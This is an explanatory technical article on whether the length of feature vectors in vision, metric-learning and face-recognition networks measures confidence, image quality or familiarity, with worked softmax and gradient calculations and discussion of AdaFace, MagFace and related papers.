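# Feature norm as a measure of confidence and input quality in vision and metric-learning networks

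## What are a feature's norm and a network's confidence?

An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector or embedding, before it identifies what the image shows. The vector's direction largely determines which object or person the network recognises. Its length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and many recognition systems discard it. But studies of face recognition, metric learning (training a network to place similar inputs close together) and unfamiliar inputs have found that the norm often varies with how clear or familiar an image is, and some methods now use it as a measure of confidence. Whether it is a sound measure depends on how the network learned and on which of at least four meanings of "confidence" is intended.

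### From an image to a probability

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, cat and horse. It receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and successive layers transform the grid into a feature vector z. In ResNet-18, a small standard image network, z has 512 entries. A final linear layer has a weight vector w and a bias b for each class, and computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, as w · z + b. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of these is the softmax confidence.

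A dot product equals the product of two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this to split the logit of class k into its parts:

logit_k = ‖w_k‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θ_k + b_k

Here ‖w_k‖ is the norm of the class weight, ‖z‖ is the norm of the feature vector, and θ_k is the angle between them. For a given image, ‖z‖ is the same in every logit, and the class weights and biases are the same for every image, so most of the information about the class must be in the cosines. Nguyen and colleagues checked this on trained networks by removing the biases and setting all weight and feature vectors to length 1. One network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, went from 94.84% to 94.82%. The largest drop among their four pairings of network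 and dataset was about 0.4 percentage points.

Now suppose that every class weight has norm 1, that there are no biases, and that a photograph's feature vector has cosines of 0.8 with dog, 0.3 with cat and 0.1 with horse. Only the norm changes from row to row:

| Norm of z | Logits (dog, cat, horse) | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.48, 0.29, 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 |
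| 10 | 8, 3, 1 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |

The network predicts "dog" every time, but its top probability rises from about 0.62 at norm 2 to about 0.99 at norm 10. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove that multiplying all logits by a number above 1 never changes the winning class and never lowers its softmax probability. Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, describe this geometrically, saying that the angle determines the class and the norm affects only the confidence. Strictly, this holds for the feature norm only when there are no biases, because scaling z doesn't scale the biases, and this can change the winning class when two logits are nearly tied.

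Engineers often soften a classifier's probabilities by dividing all its logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 5 turns the last row of the table into the middle one. Without biases, the feature norm acts as an inverse temperature that the network sets separately for each image.

Softmax confidence therefore depends on both the norm and the cosines. A vector of norm 10 with cosines 0.5, 0.45 and 0.1 also yields a top probability of about 0.62, the same as the vector of norm 2 above, though here the cosine for dog is only slightly higher than the one for cat. The top probability can't distinguish the two images, while judging by the norm alone would suggest that the network is far more certain about the second. The formula also does not determine whether the network gives long vectors to the images that deserve high confidence. That depends on training and has to be tested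 empirically.

### Feature norm and logit norm

The logits also form a vector, which has its own norm. When the feature vector's direction is fixed, the logit norm is proportional to the feature norm. In the table's second row, the feature norm is 2 and the logit norm is about 1.72; in the third row, they are 10 and about 8.6. The ratio changes with the direction. The near-tied vector also has a feature norm of 10, but its logit norm is 6.8.

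In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the feature norm ‖z‖ and the logit norm as roughly proportional. They state that the logit norm lies between σ_min‖z‖ − ‖b‖ and σ_max‖z‖ + ‖b‖, where σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest singular values of the weight matrix (the smallest and largest factors by which it stretches vectors) and ‖b‖ is the norm of the biases. In their tests with two ResNet networks on four image datasets, the biases were tiny and the two norms rose together.

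The lower half of that bound is weaker than it looks because a feature vector can grow in directions that don't affect the logits. With 512 features and 10 classes, at least 502 independent directions in feature space are perpendicular to every class's weight vector. Feature vectors in trained networks may have only small components in these directions, which would fit the measured proportionality, but the algebra doesn't guarantee this.

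The logit norm also differs from confidence. Adding 10 to each of the logits 8, 3 and 1 nearly triples their norm but leaves every softmax probability unchanged. The distinction matters in practice because face-recognition methods use the feature norm, while logit normalization, a training method against overconfidence, holds the logit norm constant.

### Why a norm has no absolute scale

If every feature vector in a network is multiplied by 5 and every class weight is divided by 5, the logits, predictions and probabilities stay the same, but every feature norm becomes five times larger. A norm of 10 in one network can therefore be equivalent to a norm of 2 in another. The scale also depends on the architecture and on the length of training, since norms tend to grow during training.

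Researchers therefore rescale norms before they use them. Kim, Jain and Liu (2022) call the feature norm "a model dependent quantity", and their training method for face recognition, *AdaFace*, standardises it with the mean and standard deviation of the current training batch. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) divides each norm by the average over the training set. Both procedures measure a vector's length relative to other vectors from the same network, and only this relative length can be compared across networks.

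Many systems avoid the issue by discarding the norm. A face-recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data, for whom it has no class weights. It stores an embedding of each enrolled person and compares a new photograph's embedding with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by both norms. Doubling the length of either vector therefore doesn't change the similarity. Dividing a vector by its norm, so that only its direction remains, is called normalization.

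To make training match this use, a loss named NormFace normalizes both the feature vectors and the class weights and sets the biases to zero, as *Inspecting class hierarchies in classification-based metric learning models* (2023) describes. The angle alone then determines the class. But cosines lie between −1 and 1, and logits that small give flat probabilities, as the first row of the table illustrates. Losses of this type therefore multiply all cosines by a fixed scale. Several popular ones also impose a margin, an extra angle or score by which the correct class must win. The network still computes each image's norm in order to normalize its feature vector, so reading the norm takes no extra computation. But neither the match score nor the value of such a loss depends on the norm, so any link between the norm and image quality must arise as a side effect.

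### Four things that "confidence" may mean

A high confidence value could mean that the input is legible. Kim and colleagues define image quality as how faithfully an image captures the original scene, and they count sharpness, noise, contrast and brightness among the factors. Researchers in biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from faces or fingerprints, use "quality" differently. *Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* (2021) separates the character of the source, the fidelity of the sample to that source, and the sample's utility, meaning its predicted contribution to recognition performance. In *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2023) use "quality" to mean utility, and distinguish it from measures of blur or of how an image looks to a person. A sharp photograph of a face turned far to one side has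 high fidelity but may have low utility.

Confidence could also mean that the input is unambiguous. Two labels fit a picture of a dog beside a cat, even if the picture is sharp. Researchers measure ambiguity by asking several people to label the same image and recording how much they disagree.

In everyday use, "confidence" usually implies a correct answer. Correctness is a property of the prediction rather than the image, so a network can misclassify a clear photograph of a single dog or guess correctly on a blurred one.

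Confidence could also mean that the input is familiar, meaning similar to the training data. If a classifier's only classes are dogs, cats and horses, none of them is correct for a photograph of a bicycle, even one that is sharp and easy for a person to recognise. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different source than the training data or belongs to an unknown class. Inputs like the training data are in-distribution.

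The evidence on feature norms covers these meanings unevenly. Results from face embeddings mostly concern legibility and biometric utility, those from OOD detection concern familiarity, and those from logit normalization concern both familiarity and how well confidence matches correctness. A positive result for one meaning is not yet evidence for the others.

Much of the literature uses just two terms here, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines them literally as uncertainty relating to chance and uncertainty relating to knowledge. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) offers a practical test. Epistemic uncertainty about an input falls when that input is added to the training set, while aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, does not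 fall with more data. By this test, the dog beside the cat is an aleatoric case and the bicycle is an epistemic one.

Blur is harder to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. The uncertainty it causes looks aleatoric because more training images can't restore the detail a blurred photograph has lost, but a second, sharper photograph might remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if one measures additional features of the input. Wrong answers can come from either kind of uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two concepts are too few to express all the quantities researchers want to express. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects definitions that contradict one another and recommends stating which task an uncertainty estimate has to solve.

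Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and then tested them on pictures of clothing. The entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes, was high for ambiguous digits but took arbitrary values on clothing. They also estimated how densely training examples fill the region around a feature vector. In a suitably regularised network, this estimate separated clothing from digits but not ambiguous digits from clear ones.

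Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found a similar split on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Of 18 methods, the best at detecting OOD images was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a feature vector lies from clusters fitted to the training classes. Its scores did not correlate with disagreement among human labellers or separate right answers from wrong ones. The OOD images were corrupted versions of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the test partly measured how legible the images were rather than how familiar. The method had also trained on the same kind and strength of corruption that the test used, and its lead vanished at the next level of severity.

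### How researchers measure success

For OOD detection, a system accepts an input when its score, such as softmax confidence or feature norm, exceeds a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

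AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Wei and colleagues tested how well the softmax confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC was 93.48%, which sounds nearly perfect, but the FPR95 was 50.33%, meaning that the system wrongly accepted about half of the house numbers.

Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated network is right on 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. In a comparison by Tian and colleagues, a standard network's ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.023 on clean images to 0.153 on corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell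 from 96.0% to 72.9%. A raw norm can do well on AUROC and FPR95, which depend only on the order of the scores, but it must be converted into a probability before its ECE can be computed.

Face and fingerprint research relies on the error-versus-discard curve to evaluate quality scores. Schlett and colleagues describe the usual version, which measures the share of same-person image pairs that a recognition system wrongly rejects. Each pair's score is the lower of its two images' quality scores. The evaluator discards pairs from the lowest score upward and recomputes the error on the rest. A useful quality score makes the curve fall quickly, whereas random scores leave it flat on average.

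The curve depends on the recognition system, the starting error and the images. It also becomes erratic when few pairs remain, and Schlett and colleagues advise against reading it at discard fractions above about 0.3, which no working system would reach. When they ranked five face-quality methods, SER-FIQ came last on ordinary web photographs but a close second on face images averaging about 31 pixels a side.

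## Why does training give some inputs longer vectors?

A network learns by gradient descent: for each batch of training images, it computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Differences in vector length are a by-product of this process, because the common losses contain no term that ties length to how clear or familiar an image is. How they arise depends on the loss. An ordinary classifier's loss falls when the vector of a correctly classified image gets longer. A loss built on cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but its gradient steps lengthen vectors anyway.

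### When the loss depends on length

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax probability of the labelled class. Suppose again that the class weights have norm 1 and that there are no biases. Write r for the norm of the feature vector and c_k for its cosine with class k, so that the logit of class k is r × c_k. For an image with label y, the loss is

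L = −r c_y + ln Σ_k exp(r c_k)

Holding the direction fixed and differentiating with respect to the norm gives

dL/dr = Σ_k p_k c_k − c_y

where p_k is the softmax probability of class k. The slope is thus the average of all the cosines, weighted by their probabilities, minus the cosine of the labelled class. If the labelled class has the highest cosine, the average is always below it and the slope is negative at every norm. More length always lowers the loss, and no finite norm is best.

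For the photograph with cosines of 0.8 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for horse, increasing the norm from 2 to 10 reduces the loss from 0.48 to 0.008 if the label is "dog". If the label is "cat", the network has misclassified the photograph, and the same increase raises the loss from 1.48 to 5.01, so shortening the vector reduces the loss.

Yuan, Yang and Zhang prove the result for correctly classified images in *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017). They note that it resembles a proposition about feature norm and ordinary cross-entropy that Wang, Xiang and colleagues proved in *NormFace*, a 2017 face-verification paper. Wei and colleagues make the same argument for the logit vector, whose norm they saw grow during training.

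But the slope flattens quickly, from −0.22 at norm 2 to −0.004 at norm 10 for the "dog" label. Yuan and colleagues show that the whole gradient vanishes as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so a confidently classified image almost stops affecting its own vector. Growth continues, but more and more slowly. With two classes whose cosines differ by 0.6, each additional unit of length eventually takes about 1.8 times as many steps as the one before. The norm at which growth becomes negligible also depends on the number of classes. A vector that points exactly along its class weight and at right angles to all the others reaches a probability of 0.999 at a norm of 9.1 with ten classes and 13.8 with a thousand.

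Cross-entropy only loosely determines the final length of the vectors, so a small change to the loss can shift it a lot. Yuan and colleagues added a penalty on short vectors that applied only to correctly classified images. In a quick test on handwritten digits with a small network, the average norm rose from 317 to 489, while accuracy rose from 88.6% to 89.4%. Another loss, which pulls each vector towards the centre of its class, gave an average norm of 192 and an accuracy of 89.0%. The average length of a network's vectors is therefore a poor measure of how good the network is.

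### How ambiguous labels limit the norm

Imagine a group of photographs that could each show a dog or a cat, and that the network can't tell apart, so that they all share one feature vector. Labellers called a fraction q of them "dog". If p is the softmax probability of "dog", the average loss over the group is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q. With only two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ra)), where a is the cosine gap, meaning the cosine for dog minus the cosine for cat. Setting p equal to q and solving for the norm gives

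r = ln(q / (1 − q)) / a

With a gap of 0.6, the best norm is about 7.7 when 99% of the labels agree, 1.4 when 70% agree and 0 when the labels split evenly. A norm of 7.7 for the 70% group would give 99% confidence to a label that is wrong 30% of the time, raising the average loss from 0.61 to 1.39. At the best norm, the softmax confidence equals the share of the group's labels that agree.

This is the clearest theoretical reason to read length as certainty, but it rests on two assumptions that a real network may not satisfy. One is that the cosine gap stays fixed across images. The loss only determines the product of norm and gap, so a network could give every image a norm of 7.7 and express a 70% probability through a gap of 0.11. If the gap were 0.1 for the 70% group and 0.6 for the 99% group, their best norms would be about 8.5 and 7.7, so the group with less certain labels would have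 the longer vectors.

In the simple case of two fixed class weights, gradient descent favours one of these solutions, because every step moves the feature vector along the difference between the weights. Vectors that start close to zero therefore end up pointing the same way and differ only in length, as the calculation assumes. Vectors that start long and point in another direction mostly rotate, so their angle reflects the classifier's certainty. Which of these happens in a deep network has to be measured.

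The calculation also assumes that the ambiguous images share a vector. But each training photograph normally has a single label, and a large network may be able to distinguish every photograph in the training set. For such a network, q is 1 for each image, however ambiguous it looks to a person, so a longer vector always lowers the loss. Ambiguous images should get shorter vectors only to the extent that the network gives similar images similar vectors, and memorising the training set weakens this effect.

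### When the loss ignores length

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. A typical method makes two altered copies of an image, called a positive pair, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and raises the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The simplest loss is the negative of this cosine. InfoNCE, a widely used alternative, also pushes the embeddings of different images apart. Face-recognition losses of the NormFace type also use only the cosine, but between an embedding and a class weight.

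Let φ be the angle between an embedding z and its partner. Moving z along its own direction changes only its length and leaves the loss as it was, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Moving z sideways by a small distance d rotates it by about d/‖z‖ radians, because the same sideways step covers a smaller angle on a longer vector. The cosine changes by sin φ for each radian of rotation. The gradient is therefore at a right angle to z, and its size is

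sin φ / ‖z‖

*Deep Metric Learning with Spherical Embedding* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2020) proves that the gradient is perpendicular to the embedding for any loss built from cosine similarities or from distances between normalized vectors. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov and colleagues) shows that InfoNCE gradients are also perpendicular to the embedding, and that their size is inversely proportional to its norm.

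The right angle makes the vector grow. With a step size of γ, one update moves z sideways by γ sin φ / ‖z‖. The old vector and the step form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new vector is its hypotenuse. By Pythagoras,

‖z_new‖² = ‖z‖² + γ² sin² φ / ‖z‖²

The new vector can't be shorter than the old one. The table shows a single update with a step size of 0.5 and an angle of 60 degrees:

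| Norm before | Size of gradient | Norm after | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.09 | 23.4° |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.01 | 6.2° |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.001 | 1.0° |

Draganov and colleagues trace the observation that such embeddings must grow to the NormFace paper by Wang and colleagues.

Long vectors also turn slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the norm increases and a step of a given size turns a longer vector less. For small steps, the rotation is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the norm. Zhang and colleagues derive this for plain gradient descent and for gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step. They find that with Adam, an optimizer that rescales steps by the recent size of the gradients, the rotation is inversely proportional to the norm itself.

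Interventions on real networks support this part of the theory. Draganov and colleagues divided all the initial weights of SimSiam, a method that only pulls positive pairs together, by 8 so that its embeddings started short. After 100 passes through ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, this had raised the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the embeddings from 40.5% to 50.2%. Smaller weights may also speed up training for other reasons. A more direct intervention multiplied each embedding's gradient by the embedding's norm, which cancels the gradient's dependence on length. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, this raised the accuracy of SimCLR, a method that uses InfoNCE, from 51.9% to 54.0%. But with this change, training failed to converge on ImageNet-100 and for methods like SimSiam.

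Zhang and colleagues treat differences in norm as a defect. When they trained networks on photographs of birds and cars with a cosine-based loss, the norms varied widely, so some embeddings changed direction much faster than others. They add a penalty that pulls each norm towards the batch average. They report that this improves recognition, but it also tends to remove any information about the images that the differences in norm might have carried.

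### From growth to familiarity

If every update lengthens an embedding, embeddings that receive more updates should be longer, but the formula implies that the effect is weak. If the angle stays constant, the norm grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of updates, so an input that appears twice as often would end up with a vector about 19% longer.

Draganov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. They placed four class centres at random on a sphere in 11 dimensions, scattered a thousand points around each, and multiplied all the points by a random matrix to produce inputs with 64 numbers. They then trained a two-layer network to bring points of the same class together, using a version of InfoNCE that relies on class labels. They measured how crowded each embedding's surroundings were by its distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. Embeddings in crowded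 regions tended to be longer. In very crowded regions, where this distance was about 0.1, every embedding had a norm above about 6.

In a second version, the most common class supplied about half of the data, the next about a quarter, and so on. During training, the average norm grew larger for the common classes than for the rare ones. This is direct evidence for a link between norm and frequency, though it comes from a small network and artificial data.

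Explaining the crowding result takes a further step, because the four classes were the same size and no point was more common than any other. Draganov and colleagues attribute the result to crowded regions receiving the most gradient updates. This can lengthen a particular embedding only if updates made for its neighbours also affect it.

Training on one input can also change the vectors of others, as a single linear layer shows. Suppose the layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix to produce a vector z. An update for x changes the output for another input x′ in the same direction as the output for x, by an amount proportional to the dot product of x and x′. An input that resembles many training inputs is therefore affected by all their updates, even if the network never trained on it, whereas the vector of an input orthogonal to all of them stays as the initial weights made it. In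 a deep network, the similarity that matters is between the images' internal features rather than their pixels. Updates on training images could therefore lengthen the vectors of new images that resemble them, which would make vector length a measure of familiarity.

### Shared weights and weight decay

Because the weights are shared, an embedding's norm is not guaranteed to grow. An update is at a right angle to the embedding of the image that caused it, but not necessarily to other embeddings. In the example with norm 1, the step was about 0.43 long. If the shared weights apply the full step to another embedding of norm 1, and that embedding is at 120 degrees to the step, its norm shrinks to about 0.87.

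Shrinkage of this kind may explain a result that contradicts the simple theory. Draganov and colleagues trained SimCLR and SimSiam for 256 passes through the data with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Without weight decay, SimCLR's embeddings kept growing, but SimSiam's could shrink. They suggest this is because the embeddings share weights, which may be unable to move each embedding independently, but they did not test this explanation separately.

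Moderate weight decay made the norms of both methods fall gradually and improved accuracy, while very strong weight decay made training collapse. Falling norms need not destroy the link with frequency. In an idealised case where weight decay acts on the embedding itself, shrinkage and growth balance when

‖z‖⁴ = f γ sin² φ / (2λ)

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and f is the share of steps that update this embedding. Doubling f again lengthens the vector by 19%. Weight decay would then lower all norms and keep their order, and the norm would reflect how often updates arrive rather than how many there have been in total. Real weight decay acts on the network's weights, though, so it may not treat all embeddings alike.

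A more serious problem is that a vector's growth depends on the angle as well as the number of updates. An update at 60 degrees adds about 25 times as much to the squared norm as one at 10 degrees. The vector of an easy image stops growing early because the image's two copies soon have nearly the same direction. The vector of a confusing image continues to grow if training keeps pulling it in different directions. If embeddings could move independently, an ambiguous image could therefore end up with a longer vector than a clear one that appeared equally often. Frequency and crowding evidently outweighed this effect in the simulations, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they always will.

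The last step, from frequency to confidence, is also an assumption. Draganov and colleagues reason that networks are more confident about inputs that are common in training, so a norm that reflects frequency should also reflect confidence. But common images can still be hard to classify. A network may confuse two nearly identical dog breeds even after training on thousands of photographs of each. The researchers did find that norm rose with accuracy on real photographs, but they leave open whether any theoretical bound connects an embedding's norm with its accuracy or its distance from the training data. Their theory also covers only the vector that the loss acts on. In SimCLR, that vector is the output of a small additional network called the projector, and the features before the projector may behave differently.

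### What each kind of training predicts

Under cross-entropy, length should follow how consistently the labels fit images of a given kind. That makes it a measure of unambiguity, and of likely correctness on images similar to the training data. Under a cosine loss, length should mainly follow familiarity. The two predictions differ for some ordinary inputs:

| Input | Cross-entropy on unnormalized features | Cosine loss |
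|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a rare dog breed with consistent labels | Long, given enough training | Short |
| Common kind of image with disputed labels | Short, unless the network memorises each label | Long |
| Blurred photograph, when much of the training set is blurred | Short if blur makes the labels hard to predict | Long |
| Photograph of an object unlike anything in training | No direct prediction | Short |

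Blur affects vector length under cross-entropy when it makes labels unpredictable, and under a cosine loss when it makes an image unusual. Neither mechanism depends on legibility itself. We can't directly predict from the cross-entropy mechanism how long the vectors of unfamiliar objects will be, because no training image constrains their length.

Only the cosine column applies to face networks trained with a NormFace-type loss. If blurred faces have shorter vectors in such a network, the explanation under this theory would be that they are rare in the training set or lack the features the network has learned to pick out in clear faces. The theory would not predict the same result for a network trained mostly on blurred surveillance images.

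## Does the norm of a face embedding follow image quality without being trained to?

In *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017) reported a link between feature vector length and image quality in a network trained to classify faces by person with ordinary cross-entropy, a loss that depends on vector length. Good frontal photographs had long vectors, while blurred faces in extreme poses had short ones. The researchers attribute this to the loss, which the network can lower by lengthening the vectors of easy faces while ignoring the rare hard ones.

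Ranjan and colleagues checked this on IJB-A, a collection of photographs and video frames of 500 people, grouped into templates that each hold images of one person. They sorted the templates into three sets by norm (below 90, 90 to 150, and above 150) and tested how well the network could tell whether two templates showed the same person. It did very poorly when both templates had low norms and best when both had high norms. The comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores the norm, so the norm predicted errors it couldn't have caused directly.

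A template's vector, however, pools the vectors of several images. If pooling means averaging, the average of two equally long vectors at a right angle is only 0.71 times as long as either one. So some templates may have had short vectors because their images differed from one another, even if each image was good.

Ranjan and colleagues credit the observation to Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, who used t-SNE to place the feature vectors of 24,502 face images on a low-dimensional map. The images at the centre were uniformly poor, with extreme views, covered faces or low resolution, and quality rose with distance from the centre. Distance on such a map isn't the norm of the original vector, so this supports a link between norm and quality only indirectly. Simple linear classifiers could also estimate how far the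 head was turned sideways from the feature vectors, to within about 9 degrees, so the vectors kept information about the image as well as the person.

Ranjan and colleagues treated the differences in norm as a defect. They added a layer that normalizes each feature vector and multiplies it by a constant α, so that every vector enters the loss with the same length. The constant can't be too small. If the class weights have norm 1 and the C classes are at least 90 degrees apart, reaching an average probability p for the correct class requires a length of roughly

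α = ln(p(C − 2) / (1 − p))

For 13,403 people and a probability of 0.9, this gives 11.7. In tests with the threshold set to accept one in 10,000 different-person pairs, the system accepted 55.3% of same-person pairs with the ordinary loss, 25.7% with α at 8, and 74.4% with α at 24. When α was trainable, it settled at a high value and the system accepted 69.8%.

Fixing the length improved recognition, but that doesn't show whether the original length measured quality. Later researchers measured the vectors' length before normalization.

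### A correlation of 0.52

Kim and colleagues looked for a link between feature norm and image quality in networks trained with normalized losses, which the norm does not directly affect. They drew 1,534 images at random from MS1MV2, a training set of 5.8 million face images. During training they had altered some images at random by blanking out everything outside a rectangle, shrinking and enlarging the image, or changing its colours and brightness. They scored quality with BRISQUE, an algorithm that doesn't need an undistorted original for comparison. Because a high BRISQUE score means poor quality, they used 1 minus the score.

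The correlation between norm and quality was visible early in training and was 0.5235 at the end. It was always higher than the correlation between quality and the softmax probability of the true class. That comparison slightly favours the norm, because Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and the relation between probability and quality was curved. The link between norm and quality does not require Kim and colleagues' own loss, since they found a similar one in a network trained with ArcFace, a widely used loss that adds a fixed margin to the angle between an embedding and the weight vector of its correct class.

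With a correlation of 0.5235, a straight line through the data accounts for only 27% of the variance in quality (0.5235 squared). Predicting quality from the norm makes the typical error only about 15% smaller than always guessing the average. If norm and quality followed a joint normal distribution, the image with the larger norm would have the better quality score in about 68% of random pairs, against 50% by chance. The norm could therefore help to sort a large batch of images, but it is a weak basis for judging a single photograph.

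The artificial alterations may also account for part of the correlation. In a sample of 1,536 training images, about 62.0% of the 600 with the lowest norms had at least one alteration, compared with about 38.5% of the rest. Popular face training sets consist mostly of good photographs, so badly degraded faces may have low norms because they are rare in training rather than because they are hard to read.

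### Pose, expression and blur

Some of the remaining variance is probably error in BRISQUE, and some may come from properties that BRISQUE doesn't score, such as pose. Yu and Wei (2024), in *Local and Global Feature Attention Fusion Network for Face Recognition*, varied such properties one at a time and measured the norms of two feature vectors from their network, a global one computed from the whole face and a local one that concentrates on informative regions.

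To represent missing parts of the face, they used photographs of heads turned by up to 90 degrees. To represent deformation, they used neutral, contemptuous, disgusted and angry faces, ranked by how many facial movements each expression involves. They also added artificial motion blur of 0, 6, 12 or 18 pixels to frontal photographs. The table gives the correlation between each change and the two norms:

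| Change | Global norm | Local norm |
|---|---|---|
| Head turn, 0 to 45 degrees | −0.441 | 0.028 |
| Expression, neutral to angry | 0.03 | −0.43 |
| Motion blur, 0 to 18 pixels | −0.584 | −0.456 |

The blur test is stronger evidence than a correlation across unrelated photographs, because the blurred and sharp versions show the same faces in the same pose. Blur reduced both the global and the local norm. But the global norm also fell almost linearly as the head turned, although turning a head doesn't make a photograph less faithful to the scene. The local norm stayed stable up to 45 degrees, dropped sharply between 45 and 60, where almost half of the face disappears from view, and then levelled off.

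A vector can be short because the image is blurred or the head is turned, and a strong expression may leave the global norm unchanged. The expression result is the least certain, because the number of facial movements is a crude measure of how much a face has changed shape. The lengths may also not be purely a side effect of training. The network adds its local and global vectors together, so their relative lengths affect the direction of the sum, and the loss depends on that direction.

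Yu and Wei use the two norms to weight the vectors in the sum. On four standard test sets, this raised average accuracy from 96.58% with plain addition to 96.67%. Such a small gain is weak evidence of how well the norm measures quality.

### How AdaFace uses the norm

AdaFace, designed by Kim and colleagues, uses the feature norm to separate two kinds of hard training faces. Some are hard because the pose or lighting is unusual, and a network can learn from them. Others are so degraded that nobody could identify the person, and a network trained to fit them may rely on clues such as clothing colour or image resolution. Both kinds produce a high loss, so the loss alone can't separate them.

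It first turns the norm into a relative score q by subtracting the mean norm, dividing by the standard deviation, multiplying by 0.33 and clipping the result to the range from −1 to 1. Only norms at least three standard deviations from the mean reach these limits. Running averages over many batches keep the mean and standard deviation stable.

The score then sets two margins. If θ is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of the correct person, AdaFace replaces that person's logit with

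64 × [cos(θ − mq) − (m + mq)]

where m is usually 0.4 and angles are in radians. The first term contains an angular margin of −mq, and the second subtracts an additive margin of m + mq. At a score of −1 the additive margin disappears and the loss becomes ArcFace. At 0 the angular margin disappears, which leaves CosFace, a loss that subtracts a fixed amount from the correct cosine.

These margins change how strongly each face affects training. The gradient contains a factor for how far the probability of the correct person is from 1, and the angular margin multiplies this by sin(θ − mq) / sin θ. The table gives the multiplier for a moderately hard face, 40 degrees from its class weight, and a very hard one at 80 degrees:

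| Score q | Angular margin | Additive margin | Multiplier at 40° | Multiplier at 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (short vector) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| 0 (average) | 0 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (long vector) | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.85 |

Among faces with long vectors, the very hard face has nearly twice the multiplier of the moderately hard one, while among faces with short vectors it has only about 0.7 times the multiplier of the moderately hard one. AdaFace therefore changes the relative weight of faces with similar norms. It doesn't give every hard face with a long vector a larger gradient, because at 80 degrees the multiplier is slightly lower for a long vector than for a short one.

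During training, AdaFace treats q as a constant, so no gradient flows through the norm. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by shortening its vectors. For the face at 40 degrees, lowering the score from 1 to −1 raises the correct person's logit from about 10 to about 29, even if the vector doesn't turn towards that person. Blocking the gradient also means that AdaFace never directly trains the norm to match image quality.

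To test the choice of the norm, Kim and colleagues replaced it with other quantities in a small network trained on a sixth of MS1MV2. On surveillance video, AdaFace averaged 35.40% with the norm, 35.17% with the probability of the true class and 34.55% with BRISQUE. CurricularFace, an earlier loss that adjusts its emphasis as training progresses, reached 32.92%. So most of the improvement over CurricularFace remained when the probability replaced the norm. The comparison with BRISQUE was also uneven, because the researchers computed its scores in advance, so the scores didn't reflect the random alterations made during training. AdaFace's success is only modest evidence that the norm in particular is a good measure of quality.

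### Image quality and difficulty

In *MagFace*, Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021) introduced a loss that trains the norm to indicate quality, but they also examined networks trained with other losses. They plotted 512 training images from MS1MV2 at the end of training. Under plain cross-entropy, an image's loss was almost independent of its norm. Under ArcFace, easy faces, whose vectors lay close to their class weight, varied widely in norm. Among hard faces, the minimum norm rose with difficulty.

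This seems to contradict the correlation that Kim and colleagues found, including in an ArcFace network, but the two papers measured different things. BRISQUE scores the image itself, while the loss and the angle to the class weight measure how hard it is for the network to classify. Kim and colleagues point out that what MagFace calls quality is closer to what they call difficulty.

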